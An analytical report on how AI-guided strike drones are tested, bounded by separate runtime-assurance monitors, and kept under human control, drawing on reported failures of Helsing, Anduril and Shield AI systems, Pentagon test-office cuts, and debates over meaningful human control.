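With a 12-week life, a developer who skips testing loses about a quarter of the possible hits, while one who tests for eight weeks loses half. With a 52-week life, the losses are 42 percent without testing and 3 percent with eight weeks of it. If only hits matter, an army in a fast adaptation cycle is therefore right to worry more about testing too long than too little.

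Untested drones may also hit civilians or the army's own troops. Suppose that 4 percent of launches do so without testing, that this share falls with testing as quickly as ordinary faults do, and that the commander counts each such strike as badly as ten lost hits. This subtracts another 0.4e^(−T/2) from the value of each launch. An untested drone is then worth nothing, because its harm cancels out its hits, and the best testing time rises to 3.3 weeks for the short-lived weapon and 6.3 weeks for the long-lived one.

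Harmful faults are probably harder to find than ordinary ones. If testing removes them three times more slowly, the best testing times become 3.8 and 9.2 weeks. If the commander instead counts each harmful strike as 50 lost hits, and testing removes the faults at the original speed, the 12-week weapon needs 5.2 weeks of testing. The best testing time depends heavily on how much weight someone chooses to give harmful strikes, and a developer whose sales depend on hits has little reason to choose a high weight.

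The model's weakest assumption is that testing uses up part of the time before the enemy adapts. This is reasonable for an update that responds to something the enemy has already done, such as painting stripes on trucks, because the enemy may change the stripes next month anyway. But it is wrong for a weapon the enemy has never seen. Russian engineers can't copy or jam such a weapon until it appears at the front, so a longer test on a closed range delays its use without shortening its useful life. The case for testing new weapons thoroughly is therefore much stronger than the model implies.

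### Combat as a test

Combat quickly produces the large number of launches that testing needs. A unit that launches 50 drones a day makes 300 launches in six days, against jammers and camouflage that a test range can only imitate. Combat can also expose failures that peacetime trials missed. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost communications under Russian jamming and failed to hit targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

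A launch is useful as a trial only if somebody records the result, and crews often can't confirm what happened to a drone that lost its video. Drones that get through are more likely to film the target until the last moment, so the recordings overstate the hit rate. If a unit publishes mostly its hits, which help it raise money, the hit rate implied by its public footage will be higher still.

This is much less of a problem for fibre-optic drones, because the cable usually carries video until impact. A developer could run homing software in the background while a pilot flies the drone by cable, then compare the software's choice of target with the pilot's. That would test target recognition in combat without letting the software steer.

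Crews also choose when to launch. If they know that the software fails in fog, they will wait for a clear day, and the results will only show how it performs in clear weather. The enemy reacts to what works. After Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews gave their aircraft different coats of paint and put tyres on them so that software trained on pictures of clean aircraft might not recognise them, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press. The strike showed that the software worked against the aircraft as they looked then, but their appearance changed within a few weeks.

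Outsiders have even less information about how well these weapons work. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on Anduril's equipment because weapons' effectiveness is restricted information, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. This leaves the companies to describe their own results. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, claimed in 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment, while former staff, officials and Ukrainian drone operators gave a less flattering account, according to The Defense Post.

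### Failures in trials and at the front

The best-documented dispute concerns Helsing, a German company that builds strike drones with AI guidance. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, relayed a Bloomberg report about the company's HX-2. According to a German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025 that Bloomberg had seen, only 25 percent of the HX-2s managed to launch in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Kyiv Post reported that, according to the presentation, Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the parts for three AI functions they were supposed to have: guidance in mid-flight, guidance onto the target, and finding targets by camera. About 40 percent of the older HF-1 drones that Helsing had delivered were still in storage.

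Helsing rejects much of this. It told The Defense Post (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*) that the presentation was "unapproved and unverified", that the HX-2 had passed its tests, and that Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000. The German ministry confirmed that its leadership had not approved the document. If the 25 percent figure is right, though, even a morning of testing would be enough to find the problem. If a drone launched properly 90 percent of the time, the chance of at least three failures in four attempts would be under 0.5 percent. Inspecting the airframe would show whether the AI parts were there.

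Anduril's failures are more varied. Two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, on the same day that the Pentagon announced another purchase of up to $50 million. The company's Ghost reconnaissance drone had trouble with Russian jamming in Ukraine. Anduril released the Ghost X to fix this, and one crashed in a US Army exercise in Germany because of what the company called a rotor problem. The improvements to the radio gave no evidence about whether the rotor was reliable. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically during a US Navy exercise in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. The software that commanded the boats had failed, and a fallback stopped them.

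Anduril replied that such failures were "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process" (DroneXL, 2025) and complained that reporters had presented a handful of setbacks without context (Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). That is a fair point about crashes on a test range, because tests are meant to expose failures. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the case as a hazard because nobody had reported any actual harm. The Altius in Ukraine is different because soldiers were relying on it.

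Developers can learn from crashes only if they record them accurately. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation by Jeans, looked at Shield AI, an American company whose V-BAT drone takes off vertically. Two people familiar with the matter told Jeans that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. In one test of software meant to detect and avoid other aircraft, the drone failed to notice a small plane carrying two employees and a child, and the plane had to turn away.

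A former product manager alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports, and that it told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously while a pilot was steering it. The company denies his claims and says its customers have had only 10 mishaps since early 2025. No court has ruled on the allegations. Removing failures from the record would have a large effect on reliability statistics. A company that reports 30 trials with three failures has demonstrated a reliability of about 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it drops the three failures and reports 27 clean trials, it appears to have demonstrated almost 90 percent.

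Reporters picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often Western drones fail. They also have little to do with frequent updates, since jamming, launch problems, a rotor problem and missing parts explain most of them. None is a documented case of a retrained model attacking the wrong target. That is only slightly reassuring, because such a strike may leave no record if the drone had lost its video link.

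### What early release can teach

Developers who favour quick release argue that it makes weapons more reliable, because crews at the front find faults faster than testers do. The model above leaves this out, since its hit probability stops rising on the day of release. If it kept rising at the same rate in use, testing would have no advantage over fighting, and the best plan would be to release at once. Over 12 weeks the unit in the example would score about 880 hits instead of 654.

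Including harmful strikes, each still counted as ten lost hits, doesn't change this if the crews' reports help to remove the harmful faults just as quickly. But if the reports reduce misses and reveal nothing about harmful strikes, which continue at the same rate as on release, the best time to release moves back to about 2.4 weeks for the 12-week weapon and 5.1 weeks for the 52-week one. The disagreement about quick release is therefore largely about whether soldiers would notice and report a harmful strike.

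Units flying the drones notice faults that are common and happen in front of them. If one drone in 20 won't take off, or the software ignores every striped truck, a unit launching 50 drones a day will know by the evening. It will also know which crate the drones came from, and it can call the developer. A test range is unlikely to find such faults faster, and it may not have any striped trucks to test the software on.

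Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose the software attacks the wrong vehicle once in 5,000 launches. The developer's 500 trial flights would miss this about 90 percent of the time, and the unit launching 50 drones a day would see it about once in 100 days, after the developer had replaced the software several times. If 100,000 drones carried that software, there would be about 20 such strikes, spread over many units. If the control links had failed, people might not realize the strikes had the same cause. A mistaken strike on friendly troops is more likely to come to light, because the victims' commander will ask questions.

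Some faults are rare because they occur only under particular conditions, such as the first snow or the loss of signals in an unusual order. When those conditions arise, the fault can affect every drone running that software version on the same day. A unit can plan around losing one drone in 20, but it may have no reserve if all of them fail at once.

Releasing a new version to some drones first limits this damage. If a unit gives the new software to 50 drones and keeps the old version on 50 others, it will probably notice a fall in the hit rate from 40 to 20 percent. To detect a fall from 40 to 35 percent reliably, it would need about 1,500 launches of each version, which would take two months at a total of 50 launches a day. A staged release therefore catches bad updates early but lets slightly worse ones through, and the losses from several of those add up.

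Speed and testing can also go together. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start of a project, test in repeated rounds, use digital models of the weapon, and keep consulting the people who will use it. GAO argued that these practices get useful weapons to soldiers sooner. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

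### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Over the same period, the Pentagon shrank the office that independently assesses its weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed in tests. The armed services run the trials, and DOT&E oversees them and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress.

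On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its civilian staff to 30, and ended its contractor support (U.S. Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He estimated the savings at $300 million a year. Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It was back up to 45 posts by January 2026.

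GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) described the effects. The number of weapon programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Staff lost access to test data for about two months when the contract ended. Those who stayed had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and they told the auditors about gaps in expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. An overseer would need that expertise to ask whether a drone's trials included realistic jamming.

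The office also oversees little of the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. In February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid trials otherwise required by law. Hegseth had acknowledged the tradeoff in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In the model's terms, he wanted a smaller T, but he didn't say how much weight he gave to harm.

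GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with one. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cuts might weaken second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still run their own tests. That is plausible for faults a service wants to find, but less convincing when the service is eager to buy, which is when an outside opinion is most useful.

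Since 30 July 2026 the public has also lost access to 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports. The office moved them to a restricted network, arguing that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from scattered details, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but the reports were one of the public's two main sources on whether major weapons work, and the law requires the office to publish them (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)).

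These cuts are weak evidence that the contest over drone control links leads to less testing. Hegseth's memorandum gave bureaucracy and cost as its main reasons, and the office mostly oversees large programmes such as fighter jets, which don't get weekly software updates. Congress may also reverse the cuts. It has already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Senator Jack Reed, who called the cuts "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

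## Limits enforced by separate onboard software

A developer who releases a new recognition model every week can't finish testing each one before the next. But some of a drone's limits, such as where it may fly and for how long, don't have to depend on that model. The developer can put them in a small separate program, check that program thoroughly once, and leave it alone while the recognition software changes. The small program monitors the more complex software during operation and overrides it at the set limits. Engineers developed this approach, called runtime assurance, for industrial control and aviation.

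### How the monitor works

Runtime assurance needs a controller, a monitor and a backup. The controller normally flies the aircraft and may be a neural network or a human pilot. Engineers call it untrusted because nobody has proved that it always acts safely. When the controller proposes an action, such as a turn, the monitor predicts the result. If the action would leave the aircraft unable to stay within its limits, the backup takes over.

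The limits take the form of a function h of the aircraft's state x, which includes its position, speed and heading. The states the monitor has to keep the aircraft in, called the safe set, are those where:

h(x) ≥ 0

A drone can be inside its permitted area and already outside the safe set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't avoid it. For a quadcopter flying at speed v straight towards a boundary at distance d, with a maximum braking rate of a, the function is:

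h(x) = d − v² / 2a

A quadcopter flying at 25 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 m to stop. If the monitor starts braking only 50 m from the boundary, the quadcopter will overshoot it by 12.5 m.

Most aircraft are too complicated for such a simple formula, so the monitor can run a simulation instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe a procedure that it repeats many times a second:

1. Calculate the state the aircraft would reach a moment later if it followed the proposed command.
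2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from that state, for example a level turn into a holding circle.
3. Check that the whole manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a state that the aircraft can maintain.
4. Pass the command on if the check succeeds, and otherwise use the backup's command.

The software passes only commands that leave the aircraft with a working backup manoeuvre, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set can always stay there, whatever its controller proposes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this guarantee is invalid if the simulation used in the proof differs significantly from the real aircraft.

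### From Simplex to the F-16

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the basic design, called Simplex, to make software easier to update. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) dealt with industrial computers that had to be reliable and easy to change. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to change control software safely while the system is running.

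*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one does the sorting. The result is correct for any new sorting program the engineer plugs in, because checking a list is much easier than sorting it.

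The best-known military use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it.

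Flying into the ground accounted for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it.

The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system normally intervenes with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can turn it off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary intervention would probably lead pilots to do so.

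The same design then spread to drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from an American standards body, sets requirements for uncrewed aircraft that contain software nobody can certify in the usual way. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet a level of assurance that depends on the harm a failure could cause. The designer must also measure every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and determine the conditions under which the monitor can detect a problem and the backup can fix it. The standard offers no assurance outside those conditions. It also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

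More recent tests used a gradual takeover. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a monitor to the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The number β sets how abruptly the backup takes over. If β were 0.5 and h measured the remaining margin in seconds, the backup would have 8 percent of the control with five seconds left, 37 percent with two seconds left and all of it at zero.

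In September 2024 the system passed all 14 test points, in which a pilot tried to break limits on height, g-force and position. The aircraft still exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the model oversimplified how its controls respond. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits. The same method had earlier stopped a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence, or virtual boundary.

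Fourteen successes demonstrate a reliability of only about 81 percent under the counting rule for failure-free trials. The case for the monitor therefore rests mostly on the proof, and the flights mainly test whether the proof's model is accurate enough. Singletary also runs a company that sells such systems.

### Limits a strike drone could carry

A strike drone could use the same arrangement, with the recognition and guidance software as the untrusted controller. The table lists limits a monitor could enforce.

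| Limit | What the monitor checks | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | The drone is inside a boundary that a commander set before launch | A position estimate and its likely error |
| Time limit | The time since launch, or since the link failed, is below a maximum | A clock |
| No new attack after link loss | A person selected the target before the last valid command arrived | A record of the operator's commands |
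| Allowed target classes | The recognition model's label is on a permitted list | The recognition model |
| Arming conditions | The drone is far enough from its crew, inside the area and has any approval it needs | Position, time and the command record |
| Abort | Nobody has sent a valid order to break off | A working link |

The time limit is the easiest to enforce because a clock works under any amount of jamming. In the earlier example, a drone that lost its link 400 m from a marked target needed 16 seconds to finish the attack. A 30-second limit after link loss would let it finish but prevent a ten-minute search. The limit would also keep a drone flying at 30 m/s within 900 m of where it lost the link, even if the drone no longer knew its position.

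Choosing the backup is harder for a weapon than for a fighter. A fixed-wing drone can circle inside its area only until its battery runs out, and each of the lost-link behaviours can cause harm if the warhead is live. The simplest backup is to keep the warhead from arming, or disarm it, and fly to a place the commander chose before launch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for this kind of software, notes that the backup doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. A strike drone's backup would not need to recognise a target.

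Limits can also conflict. If the time limit expires over a village, a rule to land at once would bring the drone down there, while a rule to fly away would keep it in the air longer. ASTM requires designers to rank the backups for such cases. For a weapon, the monitor should probably keep control once link loss or an expired timer has made it take over. Auto GCAS returns control when the danger has passed, but a strike drone that did the same could resume an attack the monitor had just stopped.

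### How much room a boundary needs

Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 30 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted area. To stay inside, it has to turn through 90 degrees before it gets there. In a level turn, the radius depends on the speed v, the bank angle φ and gravity g:

R = v² / (g × tan φ)

At 30 m/s and a bank of 45 degrees, where tan φ is 1, the drone's turn radius is 900 / 9.81, or about 92 m. If the monitor and the controls take half a second to respond, the drone covers another 15 m, so the turn must start at least 107 m from the edge. If the drone's estimate of its position can be 100 m off, the margin rises to about 207 m.

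Jamming causes errors of this size. At the 1 percent error used earlier, a drone that loses satellite navigation and estimates its movement by camera would be 100 m off after 10 km. The monitor can allow for this if the error's growth rate is known, but not for an undetected spoofed position, because the drone may then be far outside its area while h is still positive. ASTM therefore requires the system to check incoming data for consistency, for example by comparing satellite positions with the movement that other sensors record.

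The margin takes up much of a small area. In a square 1 km across, a 107 m margin on every side lets the drone fly freely over 62 percent of the ground, and a 207 m margin over 34 percent. If the position error kept growing at 1 percent, no usable ground would be left after about 39 km. To keep using the drone, a commander would have to draw a larger area, which might include a road or a village. Jamming therefore weakens this limit even if the monitor works perfectly.

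The figures are also optimistic because they leave out wind and the time the drone needs to bank. The quarter turn takes 4.8 seconds, in which a 10 m/s wind would carry the drone another 48 m towards the edge. Speed matters even more, since at 450 km/h, the lower end of the Geran-5's cruising speed, the turning radius at the same bank angle is about 1.6 km.

A rule that only forbids attacks outside the area needs a smaller margin than one that also forbids flying there. If the monitor withholds arming, the margin doesn't have to include room for the drone to turn, so it falls to 100 m for position error plus 15 m for the delay. In the 1 km square, this leaves 59 percent of the ground usable.

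### What the monitor cannot know

A monitor can guarantee limits on place, time and sequence. For example, it can ensure that the drone arms only inside a certain area, stops attacking after a certain time, and attacks only after a person approves. These guarantees hold as long as the monitor's sensors and its model of the aircraft are accurate enough.

The monitor can't guarantee that the object in view is military. A simple program can check whether a list is in order, as in Sha's sorting example, but no comparably simple program can check whether a green pickup belongs to an army. The list of allowed classes helps only if the model labels the object correctly. On the busy road in the earlier example, a monitor that checked labels would accept as a target every civilian vehicle the detector mistook for a military one.

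A developer could add a second recognition model and require the two to agree. If each model flagged 5 percent of civilian vehicles and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 0.25 percent. But two models trained on the same footage probably make many of the same mistakes, and requiring agreement would also make the drone miss more real targets. A second model makes false alarms less common but doesn't give the kind of proof that a check on time or place can.

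Limiting where the drone operates can still reduce mistakes indirectly, because the same detector's flags were far more reliable near the trenches than on the busy road. A boundary that kept the drone off the road would prevent many mistaken attacks, as long as civilians stayed out of the permitted area.

The limits also depend on the judgment of whoever sets them. Software that enforced a boundary around the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a time limit and a list of permitted targets that included propane cylinders would have allowed the July strike there.

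### Updating the vision model without a new proof

For a military that updates its software often, the main attraction of this design is that a new recognition model doesn't require a new proof of the limits. The proof holds for any command the controller might propose, whichever version of the model is running. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers don't need to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, and ASTM lists upgrades after certification among the benefits.

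A developer with a proven monitor would still need to test how well each version recognises targets, but wouldn't have to show again that the drone stays in its area or stops on time. This would help most with rushed updates, because the limits would hold even if a new model behaved badly in a way no trial had revealed.

The first condition for this promise to hold is that the monitor's code is separate from the model's. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. On a cheap drone with one small computer, a larger recognition model could take so much processing time that the monitor responds late. At 30 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds 3 m to the margin. A small second chip for the monitor would avoid this problem, and Sha's group worked on putting the simple part directly into hardware.

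The monitor's inputs have to be separate too. If the drone finds its position by matching camera images against a map, and the developer retrains that matching software along with the target recognition, the new version could produce larger position errors than the monitor allows for. Either the monitor needs another source of position data, or the developer has to show that the errors are still within the allowance.

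The second condition is control over versions. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any computer can check. If a drone accepted only signed copies of the monitor and its limits, a developer without the key could send out new recognition models every week but could not change the limits. The signed part would have to include the list of permitted target classes, because otherwise a one-line change could still add minivans to it.

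Some limits, such as the permitted area, have to change to fit each mission. A military could have a central authority sign the outer limits, such as a maximum search time, and let the unit set tighter ones for each flight.

The third condition, that nobody can override the limits in the field, is probably the hardest to keep. The off switch on Auto GCAS helped to win pilots' trust, but it may be a poor model for drones, because an F-16 pilot who turns the system off risks his own life, while a drone crew that turns off a boundary mostly risks other people's. The crew also loses a strike every time the monitor stops an attack that would have hit a real target. If false alarms are common, crews will want a way round the limits, and a developer who wants to sell drones may provide one. A limit with a low false-alarm rate, such as a simple timer, is therefore more likely to stay in use at the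 front than a strict boundary that depends on a poor position estimate.

Some updates do require a new proof, especially changes to the aircraft itself. If a heavier battery limited the drone to a bank of 30 degrees instead of 45, its turn radius at 30 m/s would grow from 92 to 159 m, and it would overshoot a boundary based on the old radius. This problem would come up often with Ukraine's separately codified guidance modules, because one module can fit many types of drone. The module's maker would need the turn radius, control delay and position error for each type.

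### Fielded systems with separate limits

Auto GCAS shows that a military can field runtime assurance on a combat aircraft and keep it in service for years. Technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). It protects the pilot and the aircraft but does not restrict what the F-16 attacks.

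Among strike and interceptor drones, the Latvian Blaze comes closest to behaving like a drone with runtime assurance, since it reportedly destroys itself when it loses its link. That is one of the limits in the table, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that the drone has runtime assurance. The rule could be in a separate program that the maker has proven, or in the same code as the target recognition, where the next update might break it. The American drone boats that stopped themselves during the May 2025 exercise also had a fallback, but an outsider can't tell how independent it was of the software that failed.

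A software monitor would be a natural way to meet the 2023 American directive's limits on the time and area of an attack, but the directive doesn't require one. Ukraine's codification process would test a geographic boundary or time limit only if the manufacturer had declared it.

To show that a weapon uses runtime assurance, its maker would have to document that the monitor runs separately from the recognition software, what assumptions the proof relies on about the aircraft and its sensors, and who can change the limits. Combat footage isn't enough, because a drone stopped by its monitor can look the same as one that broke down or went off course.

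## Where human decisions remain

Somebody has to choose the boundary and time limit that a drone's monitor enforces, usually before launch and without seeing what the drone will meet. Other human decisions are also moving earlier as software takes over more of the flight. People still decide a great deal, but they decide about more strikes at once and know less about each one.

### From steering a drone to approving its software

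| What the person decides | What the person knows | What the person can foresee | What the person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies, moment by moment | What the live video shows | The next few seconds | The attack, until impact or link loss |
| Which object to attack, by marking it | How the object looked when the pilot marked it | Most of the approach | The attack, while the link works |
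| Whether to approve a target the software suggests | The suggestion and the video around it | The approach, but not what the software overlooked | The attack, while the link works |
| The search area, time limit and target profile | Intelligence about the area, perhaps hours old | The kinds of object the drone may attack, but not which ones | Usually nothing once the link fails |
| Which software version units receive | Results on recorded footage | Average error rates on similar footage | Later launches, if units can go back to the old version |

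A pilot who steers the drone, marks a target or approves an attack sees the object before the drone strikes it. A commander who sets a search area may never see it, and a developer who releases a recognition model may not know where units will use it. The commander's and developer's decisions also affect more strikes, so even a rare fault in a released model can cause many bad strikes, while a pilot who misjudges a vehicle causes one.

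People make an even earlier decision when they choose training data. If Russian troops drive ordinary pickups, a volunteer labelling footage has to decide whether an unmarked pickup near a trench counts as military. If the volunteer labels it military, the network learns that such pickups are targets, and a searching drone may attack one on any road. A civilian pickup becomes a lawful target only through its use, and the ICRC notes that judging this depends on context that is hard to capture in a target profile. The volunteer has in effect made a targeting decision in about 20 seconds, without seeing the road and perhaps without belonging to the army.

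### What counts as enough control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became the focus of the international debate. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the political scientists Bode and Watts, sets a demanding standard for it. The person has to understand the situation, know how the targeting system works and where it is weak, and be able to question the machine's choice. Bode and Watts add that the person should be able to abort the attack.

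The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, so the phrase covers both a guided missile and a ship's automatic gun, and it sets no minimum. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control, and cites the view that involving a person in a decision helps ensure that somebody is accountable for it.

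The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object it will strike, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. Commanders can make that judgment only under tight limits on area, time and targets. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It wants to ban those whose effects the operator can't adequately predict and those that target people. Its latest working paper (ICRC, 2026) also proposes allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out attacks on pickups and petrol stations.

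Suppose a drone loses its link and then searches for tanks for ten minutes over trenches that civilians have left. The ICRC's approach could allow this, but Bode and Watts' conditions could not, because nobody can question the software's choice at the time. Under the American phrase, the officials who review the weapon decide.

The disagreement is about whether judgment before launch can replace judgment at the moment of attack. In the earlier example, moving the same detector from a busy road to the trenches raised the share of flagged objects that were military from 47 to 97 percent, so the choice of area before launch can largely determine that share. This favours the ICRC's approach, as long as the commander's information about the area is still true when the drone arrives.

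In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose replacing the idea of human control with human command. They argue that "control" assumes a person managing a simple machine step by step. Their alternative borrows from mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose and limits and trusts subordinates to work out the method. They find that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

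The analogy between a drone and a subordinate is weakest on trust. Australian doctrine says that trust depends on competence at the assigned task, which a commander learns over months of working with a subordinate. A drone whose recognition model changes every week is more like a new subordinate every week. A lieutenant who sees that the army has left the road can also call off the attack because it no longer serves the commander's purpose, while a searching drone has only its target profile to go by.

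### How control wears away

Bode and Watts studied air defence, where at least 89 militaries use systems that detect, track and can shoot down aircraft and missiles. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems from around the world, then examined how people and machines interacted in four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that was "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator with little to do for hours may suddenly have seconds to judge whether the machine is wrong.

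Bode and Watts's cases include the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CNAS (2017), a study from a Washington think tank, attributes these incidents to a mix of human and machine failures. Because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, their study can show how human control weakens, but not how often this happens or whether crews with less automation would have made fewer mistakes.

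Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces it to users, technical design and organisations. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. With target lock, the pilot chooses the target before the software does anything, so there is no suggestion to trust too much. The Hornet's software ranks possible targets for an operator to approve, which leaves the operator much more exposed to automation bias.

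An invented example shows how an organisation can encourage operators to approve every recommendation. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 95 are right. An operator who approves everything gets 95 good strikes and 5 bad ones. A careful operator rejects half of the bad recommendations and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the good ones, which leaves about 90 good strikes and 2.5 bad ones. The careful operator is right about only 93 of the 100 recommendations, compared with 95 for the operator who approves everything. If the army ranks units by confirmed hits, careful checking lowers a unit's rank. If a commander counts each bad strike as ten lost hits, as in the earlier testing model, the careful operator is clearly better.

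Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He argues that operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, and that an operator who disagrees and turns out to be right changes nothing. But an operator who correctly rejects a target prevents a bad strike. The operator gets no credit for this because a strike that never happened leaves little evidence, while a missed tank may be visible to everybody.

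The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, reports that the Avengers recognition platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week and raises the question of when human checking becomes a fiction. At that rate, one analyst working 40 hours a week would have 12 seconds for each detection, and ten analysts would have two minutes. Whether human checking is meaningful at that volume also depends largely on how many people the army assigns to it, and adding analysts costs little compared with the munitions.

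### When a person does worse

Some critics doubt that human control always improves decisions. An essay in War on the Rocks points to ships' self-defence systems, which must react faster than people can, and argues that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better remedies. A Red Cross working paper for the UN weapons talks, CCW (2019), says that human supervision is "not a panacea", because of automation bias, poor awareness of the situation and the moral distance that a machine puts between people and their acts.

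People can also misread correct data from a machine. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending.

A person in control does not necessarily want to obey the law. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed describes a discussion at an improvised drone school near Kyiv about attacking medical evacuations, in which some students treated doubt about who was protected as permission to strike. This is one man's account of one class, but it is some evidence against the common assumption that keeping a person in the decision keeps the decision lawful.

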